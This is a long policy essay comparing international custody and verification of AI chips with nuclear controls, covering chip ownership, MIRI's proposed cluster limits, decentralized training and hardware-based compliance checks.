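An international body could take title to every AI chip on Euratom's terms for almost nothing. Google would still use its chips, rent them out and bear the loss in value as they aged. Its customers would notice even less, because many of them don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, reports in its dataset *AI Chip Owners* that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. It estimates OpenAI's share alone at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

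Euratom is also a weaker precedent for chips than it appears. Under Article 91, national law decides who owns everything not assigned to the Community, including reactors and centrifuges. If, as Sastry and colleagues note, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, Euratom has never owned the equivalent of a chip. By contrast, the AEC owned its enrichment plants, and the Authority proposed in 1946 would have owned all such plants worldwide.

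### The cost of buying the chips

An international body would have to buy the chips outright to get more than a Euratom-style title. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* count made after their first-quarter results and reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the total at $720 to 740 billion at the end of October, with more than $515 billion already spent.

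The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the agency's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The four companies plan to spend as much as the agency's entire regular budget about every six hours.

The comparison shows the difference in scale but exaggerates the price of the chips, because capital investment also pays for land, buildings and power equipment, and in Amazon's case for warehouses. The IAEA inspects nuclear material and rarely buys any. Its one large purchase, the uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, relied on about $150 million in donations.

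A better estimate starts from the existing stock. In January 2026 Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch later estimated that Google had about 5 million, a quarter of the total, which implies roughly 20 million worldwide. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the stock would cost between $470 billion and $625 billion. This is probably too high for the chips counted, because newer models do more work per dollar and used ones sell at a discount. But it leaves out chips installed during 2026 and the buildings that house the chips. The buyer would also have to keep buying as new chips came out.

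Even the current owners find the expense hard to cover. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in the third quarter, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares. Governments can borrow more than companies. The European Union agreed to raise up to about €800 billion for pandemic recovery, so a purchase on this scale is possible. But the EU's members were borrowing in an emergency, and they spent the money on their own economies.

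A body that wanted only one large cluster could pay much less. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized powers build advanced AI together, and projects that the leading cluster of 2028 will cost $20.6 billion. Spending in 2026 suggests that this is too low. A group of rich countries could afford even several times that price, but everyone else would keep their chips. The project would create another AI developer, which would have a monopoly only if governments separately banned its competitors.

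### Who would have to sell

A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, with the second and last rows worked out by subtraction.

| Owner | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Google | about 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 46% |
| Chinese companies together | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 24% |

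The combined share of the five American companies rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that the Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling may be substantial, but probably does not amount to the millions of chips needed to close the gap.

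Abecassis and colleagues instead put the shares at 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. Their chart covers about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's total, so Epoch AI's lower figure for China is probably more accurate.

Concentrated ownership would make a purchase simpler to negotiate. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules for the most advanced AI can focus on five to ten large companies. Agreements with five sellers would cover more than two-thirds of the stock, although buying the last quarter would mean negotiating with a great many smaller owners.

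The politics would also be harder. The United States would give up most of the chips the international body acquired, and China would get a say over them in exchange for a much smaller stock of its own. The United States was in a similar position in 1946, but Truman was offering government property. A president making the same offer today would first have to get the chips from Google, Microsoft and other companies, and ask Congress for the money to buy them.

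Even finding the legal owner can be difficult. Some data centres belong to joint ventures or to companies that investors set up for a single project. Epoch AI gives xAI's sites and Meta's planned Hyperion data centre as examples, and warns that it assigns ownership without strict legal criteria. No public register lists who legally owns each chip.

### Compulsory purchase and existing loans

If owners refused to sell, governments would have to take the chips by law. An international body would have no such power, so each state would have to acquire the chips on its territory and then transfer title to the body. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and courts usually set this at market value. The president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure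 of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it.

Market value would be open to dispute. A ban on large training runs would probably reduce the price of AI chips, so a government might be tempted to impose the ban first and buy the chips later. But American courts generally disregard changes in value caused by a government's own project. The companies would argue that the ban and the purchase were one project, and they might recover the pre-treaty price.

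Restricting how owners use their property is usually cheaper than taking it, because a government doesn't have to compensate them unless the limits are very severe. It is more likely to owe compensation if it physically takes the property away. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government owed raisin growers compensation for requiring them to hand over part of their crop. The owner of a small cluster might make a similar claim if a treaty forced them to move it into someone else's building. The claim would be weaker than the growers', since the owner would keep title and could still use the chips remotely.

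Lenders may also have a claim on the chips, which was not true of the plutonium at Hanford. A company that owns a cluster may have pledged it as collateral for a loan. In 2023 CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia processors. If a borrower in that position stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and sell them.

A treaty that transferred title would have to deal with these pledges. If it cancelled them, the lenders would lose their security and demand compensation, and many could probably call in their loans at once. If it left them in force, a bankruptcy might let a lender sell chips that the international body owned. The safest course would be to pay off the loans from the purchase price before paying the companies the rest.

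### Who would run the data centres

An international owner would need people to keep the chips working. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) met a similar need at its plants by hiring contractors. About 185,000 people worked in atomic energy in the United States in 1964, many of them for private companies in plants that the AEC owned. That year, the AEC decided to divide the work at Hanford among several contractors, which it could do without transferring ownership of the plants.

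An international body could do the same and pay Google or Microsoft to run the data centres it had bought from them. It might have little choice at first, because Google designs its own AI chips, which supply most of its computing power, and its engineers know far more about running them than any outsider. But the company would then keep custody of the chips, and the new owner would need inspectors to check how the company used them.

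Training advanced models would take a different group of people. Abecassis and colleagues think that Meta has struggled to catch up with the leading AI developers, despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it had too few top researchers. They are hopeful about recruiting for a multinational project, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left those countries for American companies, and they may not accept lower salaries to return.

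### Control without a purchase

Article V of MIRI's draft would consolidate chips without changing their owners, so governments would not have to buy them. Governments would still have costs, such as building space to house chips from smaller clusters. But they would not have to value millions of processors, settle with the lenders or wait for lawsuits over compensation, any of which could take far longer than the 120 days the draft allows for consolidation.

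The draft also keeps the main advantage of ownership in the 1946 plan, which would have made any enrichment plant not owned by the Authority illegal. Under MIRI's rules, any cluster above the size limit that a government has not declared is a violation, whoever owns it. To identify violations, inspectors need a complete list of lawful sites, which can include private property.

Belfield describes a middle course in which companies would need to accept oversight to get the newest chips. A partnership between companies and a US-led group of governments could carry out the largest training runs at secure sites. The partnership would need to control those sites, but other companies could keep their own chips for other work.

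The best remaining argument for international ownership is that a company that owns chips can profit by using them for forbidden training, while a public body has no shareholders to satisfy. This argument is much weaker if the public body hires the same companies to run the chips. General Electric, which ran Hanford for the US government, had no lawful customers for the plutonium made there, but an AI company running an international data centre could use a few weeks of unrecorded computing to improve a model it already sells.

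## Civilian use and the question of which chips to include

Almost nobody outside the weapons programme had a use for Hanford's plutonium, so it had no lawful buyers. Eighty years later, separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium still have few civilian uses.

Civilian highly enriched uranium is used mainly in research reactors, where it lets a small core produce an intense beam of neutrons. Isotope producers have also used it to make molybdenum-99, the source of the radioactive tracer in many heart and bone scans. Low-enriched uranium usually works for both purposes. In 1978 the United States began helping reactor operators switch to it, and more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants have since converted or closed. At the start of 2022 the United States stopped exporting highly enriched uranium for medical isotopes, after concluding that those exports were no longer needed to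 meet American patients' needs. Several high-performance reactors still use highly enriched uranium while engineers develop a replacement fuel.

Plutonium's only sizeable civilian use is as recycled reactor fuel. Some power companies, mostly in France, burn it mixed with uranium, though the mixture costs more than ordinary fuel. Britain separated about 140 tonnes of civilian plutonium, or 17,500 significant quantities at 8 kg each, and never found a good use for it. In January 2025 the government decided to turn the stock into a stable solid and bury it.

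The public depends on low-enriched uranium, which fuels most of the world's 440 or so power reactors. Lilienthal's board hoped to leave ordinary users with such "denatured" material, in which fissile isotopes are mixed with others that make it unsuitable for bombs. This works for uranium but not reliably for plutonium, because weapon designers can use almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes. But an international custodian could lock up all civilian stocks of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium without causing a blackout.

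The same AI chips that could train a forbidden model are also used to answer students' questions. Because chips can't be separated into safe and dangerous grades, a custody regime has to decide which ones to include by quantity. Almost any threshold that covers the dangerous clusters will also cover services that a large part of the world uses.

### Who uses the chips

OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence group and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 30–40% of the world's AI compute, depending on how many of the chips sold by then were running.

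Most of the rest is used for less well-known work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists smaller language-model companies, image and audio generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and advertisements people see. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta divided its AI chips about equally between recommenders and advanced AI. An international body that took custody of Meta's data centres would therefore also become responsible for running Instagram's feed.

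Estimates differ on how the industry divides its computing between training and inference. OpenAI's split is the best documented. In 2024 the company used more compute for research and training than for inference, and in 2025 the split was roughly even. Much of the 2024 research and training compute went to experiments, and less went to final training runs.

*Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a paper by the investment firm Activant Capital, estimates that inference accounts for about two thirds of the whole industry's AI compute, up from one third in 2023. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* predicts that inference will overtake training only by 2030, and ABI Research's *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) predicts that it will do so by 2033. The figures differ partly because they measure different things. McKinsey counts electricity demand, while the analyst firm Futurum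 counts spending in one part of the market, where training's share fell from 73.9% in 2022 to 41.4%. The safest estimate of inference's share in 2025 is about half, and it has probably grown since.

Even a complete ban on training would thus leave roughly half the chips in lawful use. This makes custody harder to use as a punishment. If inspectors seal a plutonium store after a violation, hardly anyone outside the plant notices. If a custodian switched off a large AI data centre, it would cut off hospitals, software companies and millions of private customers who had done nothing wrong, and their governments would press the custodian to restore service.

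### The line at 16 chips

The standard nuclear safeguards agreement also lets a state ask the IAEA to exempt up to one kilogram of fissile material, an eighth of what the agency assumes a plutonium bomb needs. This limit applies to the whole country, so nobody can accumulate enough exempt material there for a bomb. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents instead applies to each cluster, so a country may have any number of smaller clusters.

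MIRI explains the choice of 16 in notes on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The limit has to be low because someone with a modest number of chips can break the training rules. MIRI assumes that each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that speed, 16 of them pass the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days. The owner of an undeclared cluster that size would need unusual patience to break the ban, because reaching the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take two years.

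The table extends the calculation to other cluster sizes. It assumes that larger clusters lose no efficiency and that every H100 costs what it did in 2025.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approximate cost of the chips | MIRI's view of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | $500,000 | Challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | $3 million | Quite difficult below this size |
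| 1,000 | 12 days | $31 million | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | $310 million | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | $3.1 billion | Easy |

Mid-sized clusters are difficult to regulate because a few hundred chips could escape notice and still finish a prohibited run within weeks. If the limit were 1,000 chips, the owner of such a cluster would have nothing to hide until the run began. MIRI therefore sets the limit well below the size that inspectors can be confident of finding, and relies on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers to detect clusters between those two sizes.

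An even lower limit would be harder to enforce because it would cover many more owners. Very few private individuals have 16 H100s, and spending half a million dollars on them is a deliberate choice. MIRI acknowledges that the limit might have to fall to 8, the number in a standard server. University departments and small companies own these servers, and two of them can fit in an ordinary office.

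Newer chips are bringing the present limit down to that level anyway. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, is a little over twice as fast, so a server with eight B200s equals about 18 H100-equivalents. That is over the limit of 16, so the server would have to move into a monitored facility, while one with seven would fall just under the limit. Nvidia's most powerful desktop cards are also closer in performance to data-centre chips than most people assume, usually within a factor of ten. MIRI leaves it to a technical body to decide which of these cards count as AI chips, and that decision could affect far more people than the limit does.

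MIRI also considers lowering the limit in stages. Governments could include sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. A nuclear precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not cover underground explosions because they were difficult to detect. However, a staged approach would give owners of small clusters warning and time to hide their chips.

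### Phones and home computers

Plan A leaves consumer devices outside its controls. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander defends this exemption by arguing that small chips are a very poor substitute for large ones. Training needs a lot of memory and constant communication between processors, so a few hundred phones with the combined speed of an H100 would do far less useful work than an H100. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many devices, but not in secret.

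Under the plan, governments would act if consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level. At current rates it would reach that level in the mid-2030s, though an economic boom driven by AI could make this happen sooner. Governments would introduce cap-and-trade, limiting total production and letting manufacturers buy and sell permits, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or do both. Production of the redesigned chips would not be limited. Alexander expects a temporary tax on devices at worst, and no licences for owners.

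A doubling would reduce the share of devices needed only to between 2.5 and 5%, which still sounds like a lot. The planners would act at this point, which suggests they do not consider the margin very wide. Their estimate is also for a frontier model, and a treaty with a much lower ceiling would have a much smaller margin. MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is roughly a five-hundredth of what xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025. If the same ratio holds, about 0.01 to 0.02% of the world's phones and computers could reach it, and a large government might have that many in its own offices.

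Nobody has trained a large model on phones, and the memory and communication problems may make the real numbers much higher. The evidence is better for home computers with good graphics cards, because several groups have used them for training.

### Training over the internet

In a data centre, thousands of chips each process part of the training data and then exchange their corrections to the model's weights over extremely fast connections, many thousands of times in a run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long the same training would take over home internet connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, each exchange would take about eight days. The run needs some 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

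Researchers have found two main ways around this. The first is to communicate less often and send less each time. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing its updates with the others. Participants can also send only the largest updates, rounded to very low precision. The second is to divide the model, so that each participant holds a few layers and passes compressed results to whoever holds the next ones. This suits home computers because no single machine needs enough memory for the entire model.

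Two training runs published in 2026 show how far each method has got. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest run of this kind so far. Anyone could join, and participants compressed their corrections more than 146-fold. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report using the second method to train Pluralis-8B in 40 days on 330 contributed machines, which joined and left throughout. The network achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

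The table compares these with INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) of text. The last column uses Grok 4 as the frontier model, with training compute of roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Total FLOP | Share of Grok 4's compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.01% | Up to 112 H100s |
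| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.1% | Servers with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.005% | Mostly consumer graphics cards |

These shares are probably too high now, since developers have since trained larger models than Grok 4. But all three runs were above MIRI's monitoring threshold, and Covenant-72B used almost half the compute that MIRI would allow anyone to use. It ran on data-centre chips, and each participant's server was just over the 16-chip limit, so under MIRI's rules the servers would already have been in monitored facilities.

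Pluralis-8B is the better test of whether ordinary computers matter, and its result is reassuring for now. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or roughly 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which nine H100s could match at the speed MIRI assumes. A single lawful cluster of 16 H100s could have trained the model in under three weeks without recruiting participants.

A government that wanted to cheat would do better to link many clusters that each fell just below the limit. This would still break MIRI's rules, which cover the total size of a training run, but inspectors would have no large building to find. A run a thousand times the size of Covenant-72B would take about 3,400 clusters of 16 H100s, running for 100 days, if linking them wasted no computing. The chips would cost $1.7 billion. In practice, much would be wasted. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant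 to eight in DiLoCo is equivalent to cutting the compute by a third, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 participants implies six times as much computing for the same result. A rich state could still pay for this, but it would have to hide hundreds of thousands of chips in thousands of places and keep everyone who looked after them quiet.

Open projects are easier to stop than they sound because they still rely on central services. Pluralis ran a program that admitted each new machine to the training run, and Covenant's participants exchanged their corrections through storage rented from Cloudflare. A government could target those services instead of the contributors' computers. Organisers might eventually do without them, since Avraham and colleagues designed their training system to work without a central controller. No participant in that system ever holds the complete model, which would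 also make it harder to say who was responsible for it.

### How long ordinary computers can stay outside

The answer depends heavily on the ceiling. Plan A lets companies keep training frontier models in licensed data centres, so home users would have to catch up with models that keep advancing. Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year. If both trends lasted, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, at least this decade, because organisers would have to find a huge number of machines.

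The main comparison in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. The paper reports that Folding@home had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and performed 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. In 100 days, a network of that speed could complete a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is similar to the runs behind GPT-4 and other leading models of its generation but well short of the frontier in 2026.

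It is also 20 times MIRI's ceiling. A network as fast as Folding@home could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in five days, or in seven weeks at a tenth of the efficiency. A low ceiling is meant to be cautious, but it also means that home computers could exceed it sooner. MIRI's protection against this is that volunteers would have to recruit one another in public, where the police could see them. That should work against enthusiasts, but it would work less well against a state that ordered its own universities and ministries to take part.

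Better algorithms shorten the time further under either plan. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, MIRI would have to cut its limit from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two within two years to block the same capability, and a good desktop computer would not be far below the new limit. Scher and colleagues accept that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but they doubt anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. This is one of their main reasons for restricting AI research. Plan A would instead require companies to publish their training methods, which would help home users as much as anyone else.

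An agreement signed now could exempt phones, laptops and gaming computers. If it applied only to frontier-scale training, the exemption would probably last into the early 2030s, and scattered data-centre chips would cause trouble well before phones did. With a fixed ceiling as low as MIRI's, the exemption might last only two or three years unless the restrictions on research worked. Governments would then have to raise the ceiling, change how manufacturers design consumer chips, or start inspecting private computers.

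## Switching the same chips between permitted and forbidden work

An inspector can count every chip in a declared data centre and still not know what the chips are computing. A nuclear inspector learns much more from counting and measuring, because power station fuel cannot explode and the inspector can measure how far it is from material that can.

### The grades of uranium

Uranium metal enriched to 3 to 5% uranium-235 cannot sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb in any quantity, because the uranium-238 slows and absorbs too many neutrons. A state that has only reactor fuel must enrich it further to make a bomb, which takes time and an enrichment plant. The IAEA categorizes nuclear material by this difference. Its 2022 safeguards glossary lists plutonium and highly enriched uranium as "direct use" material, which a state could make into a bomb without further enrichment, and natural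 and low-enriched uranium as "indirect use" material. One significant quantity of low-enriched uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235, three times the figure for highly enriched uranium, and amounts to about 1.7 tonnes of uranium at 4.5% enrichment.

The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It assumes the state has already built the necessary plants, practised with substitute metals and made the rest of the weapon. The table compares these estimates with the IAEA's 2001 timeliness goals, which are its target times for detecting a diversion.

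| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other fresh compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A fully prepared state with a store of plutonium metal could finish its bomb parts before the agency's deadline for noticing the loss. The deadlines for low-enriched uranium and spent fuel more closely match the time a violator would need. The agency may allow itself longer in countries where it has concluded that no hidden nuclear activity exists.

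By the standard formula for separating isotopes, enriching natural uranium to the 4.5% used in reactor fuel takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach the 90% used in bombs, and enriching it to 20% takes more than nine tenths. A state that started with 4.5% fuel would need roughly 1,300 SWU to make one significant quantity, compared with about 5,000 from natural uranium. But it would still need centrifuges, and a plant that enriches beyond its permitted grade leaves evidence. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can identify single particles of highly enriched uranium.

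### The failure of denatured plutonium

Lilienthal's board hoped that denaturing plutonium by mixing in another isotope would draw a similar line. Isotopes of one element behave alike chemically, so a violator would need a separation plant to undo the mixing. In its report, which Atomic Archive reproduces, the board judged that companies could safely run power reactors on denatured material under light supervision. A state that seized the contents of one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

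The board expected that about half of a future atomic power industry could run on denatured fuel and be open to competition, while the Authority kept the other half. If denaturing did not work, the Authority would have to own or closely guard much more of the industry.

Within weeks, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, warned that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. In their statement of 9 April 1946, also reproduced by Atomic Archive, they estimated that a state would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. They added that it would be unwise to count on even one year unless inspectors were reasonably sure that no such plant already existed.

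The scientists had plutonium-240 in mind as the isotope for plutonium, but secrecy kept them from naming it. *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2018) reports that plutonium-240 splits spontaneously about 40,000 times as often as plutonium-239 and releases neutrons each time. A stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the core is fully compressed, so the bomb blows itself apart early. In July 1944 this problem forced the Los Alamos laboratory to abandon its simplest plutonium design, which would have fired one piece of metal into another.

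If the chain reaction starts too early, the explosion is weaker but still happens. Even if it starts at the worst possible moment, a simple first-generation bomb releases the energy of one or a few thousand tonnes of TNT, according to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997). The radius of destruction would be about a third of Hiroshima's. More experienced designers could build a considerably more powerful bomb.

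The US government knew that reactor-grade plutonium could be used in bombs long before it said so publicly. It exploded a device containing reactor-grade plutonium in 1962 but did not disclose the material until 1977. In the meantime, West Germany defended its sale of a reprocessing plant to Brazil by claiming that weapons needed plutonium with no more than 2% plutonium-240, a figure that American weapons had exceeded since 1949. In September 1976 a research team under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter found two declassified memos from 1945 that gave the Nagasaki bomb's minimum yield as about one kiloton. Officials tried to reclassify the information and, when they could not, began telling people in briefings that bomb makers could use any plutonium isotope.

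Jones was a member of Wohlstetter's team and has argued one side of this dispute for most of his career. The other side, mainly people in the nuclear industry who want to recycle plutonium, replies that such bombs would be unreliable and that no country would choose them. The US Department of Energy confirms that every state with plutonium weapons has preferred to make purer plutonium for them. But those states had time to build special reactors. Jones estimates that Japan would need three to five years to make purer plutonium this way, but only days or weeks to turn its existing civilian stock into bomb cores.

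The IAEA applies the same safeguards to nearly all plutonium. It exempts only material that contains at least 80% plutonium-238, which gives off too much heat for a stable weapon. When no safe grade exists, inspectors treat the whole stock as dangerous. This rule is workable for separated plutonium because so few people use it. Applying it to AI chips would put every large commercial data centre in the strictest category.

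### One cluster with many uses

A cluster that answers customers' questions this week could spend next week training a drug-design model or a model that a treaty forbids. The operator only has to load different software and data, because the chips, cables and cooling stay the same. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, treat this as a central weakness of the nuclear comparison. They argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, while no "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists find new medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

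The line between permitted and forbidden nuclear work is not entirely sharp. France reprocesses plutonium for civilian fuel, and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. An enrichment plant therefore poses much the same problem as a data centre, which is why the 1946 board did not want states to own one. But an enrichment plant that breaks the rules leaves physical evidence, because it produces uranium of the wrong grade, which inspectors can find and weigh. A forbidden training run produces a file and leaves the chips looking exactly as they did before.

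### How long a breakout takes

Consider a cluster of 100,000 H100s, each able to perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. In a day of 86,400 seconds the cluster performs

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

It would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. The table gives the time to other totals and includes a column for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That column optimistically assumes that all the chips could work on a single run without extra losses.

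| Total FLOP | Significance | 100,000 H100s | 1.7 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Ceiling in MIRI's draft | 7 hours | 25 minutes |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | The EU's AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities above this | 2.9 days | 4 hours |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Ten times the EU's figure | 29 days | 41 hours |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Roughly the training compute of Grok 4 | 5 months | 8.5 days |

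Twenty-nine days is almost exactly the IAEA's goal for detecting the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. By that standard, a large commercial data centre needs checking as often as a store of bomb material. Larger owners of chips need even closer monitoring, because a company with ten times as many chips finishes its training run in about a tenth of the time, whereas a state with ten tonnes of plutonium metal still takes a week or so to make its first bomb parts. Monthly visits might catch a forbidden run on 100,000 H100s, but monitoring of the largest owners would have to be continuous.

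A violator could also divert computing time in small amounts over a long period. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity disappears at once, from protracted diversion, in which small losses add up to a significant quantity. If the owner of the 100,000 H100s secretly used 8% of their time, the forbidden run would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year. An owner of 1.7 million would need less than half a percent, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5% of that owner's computing to rule out such a run.

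The calculation leaves out preparation, such as collecting data and running the many experiments that come before a final training run, so it understates how long a breakout would take a newcomer. But an AI company that trains permitted models would have done most of this preparation legally, and the IAEA's estimates for bomb parts also assume that a violator has finished preparing.

### Checking what the chips do

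Several proposals would let inspectors check the computing itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, and traces the idea of signed training logs for regulators to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. In Shavit's scheme, built-in software on each chip would save a snapshot of the model's weights at intervals and compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. The chip would sign each fingerprint and store it or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The inspectors would later choose chips at random and ask the owner for a training history that matched the fingerprints.

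The sample can be small. If a forbidden run occupied 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one chip used in the run 95% of the time. But an owner who replaced the chips' built-in software, or extracted the secret key that signs the fingerprints, could falsify the logs. The logs alone also cannot prove that the owner did the training they describe.

To check that, inspectors could repeat part of the work. They would start from one snapshot, run the declared program on the declared data, and see whether the result matched the next snapshot, allowing for small rounding differences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) combines such tests with "compute accounting", in which the owner lists everything the chips have done, the inspectors repeat a sample, and the two sides add up the hours to see whether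 enough remain unexplained for a violation.

The weak point is knowing how long honest work should have taken. Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s claims to get 40% of their peak speed but really gets 45%. The declared work will be correct in every detail but take only eight ninths of the reported time. By using the remaining ninth for undeclared work, the owner could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under eight months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes both estimating the best achievable speed and detecting programs and data that a violator has designed to fool a repeat test among its unsolved research tasks.

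Limits on the links between chips do not require the inspector to look at the program. Training needs heavy traffic between chips, whereas a chip that serves customers mostly sends out short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside, which are enough for sending answers but not for training. This is the closest thing to a denatured chip, since the hardware remains useful for serving customers but becomes much worse for large training runs.

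The inspector can see the cables and network equipment but can't tell what the chips inside a group are doing. At 40% of peak speed, a group of 128 H100s would take 62 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This kind of limit would therefore work well against a run of that size if the groups could not cooperate. The same 128 chips would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in seven and a half months.

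Whether separate groups of chips can train a model together depends on the training method. One proposal that Ansari describes would limit traffic outside an authorised group to less than one gigabyte per second. At that speed and two bytes per weight, a group would need about 22 minutes to send one set of corrections for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and all the exchanges in the training run would take ten years. DiLoCo exchanges corrections less often, which would cut the total to about a week. A state determined to cheat might accept the lost efficiency, so the limit, like plutonium-240, would hinder a capable violator without stopping it.

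Monitored enclosures would give inspectors the most information. In designs known as FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a sealed case holds the AI chip and a separate security processor. The processor can check instructions and data entering or leaving the chip, count operations, and compare the chip's memory with the declared work. If someone breaks into the case, the device erases its secrets or permanently disables the chip. Inspectors would learn only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether a run stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

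Such a device can answer only the questions its designers anticipated, and each government must trust that the other has not hidden a back door in it. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an earlier technology for sealing off part of a processor. Nvidia's H100 already has a similar protected mode, but Ansari says it does not yet work across many chips at once, as a frontier training run would require. Ansari suggests aiming for cases that show tampering instead of cases that nobody can open. IAEA seals on nuclear stores also show tampering.

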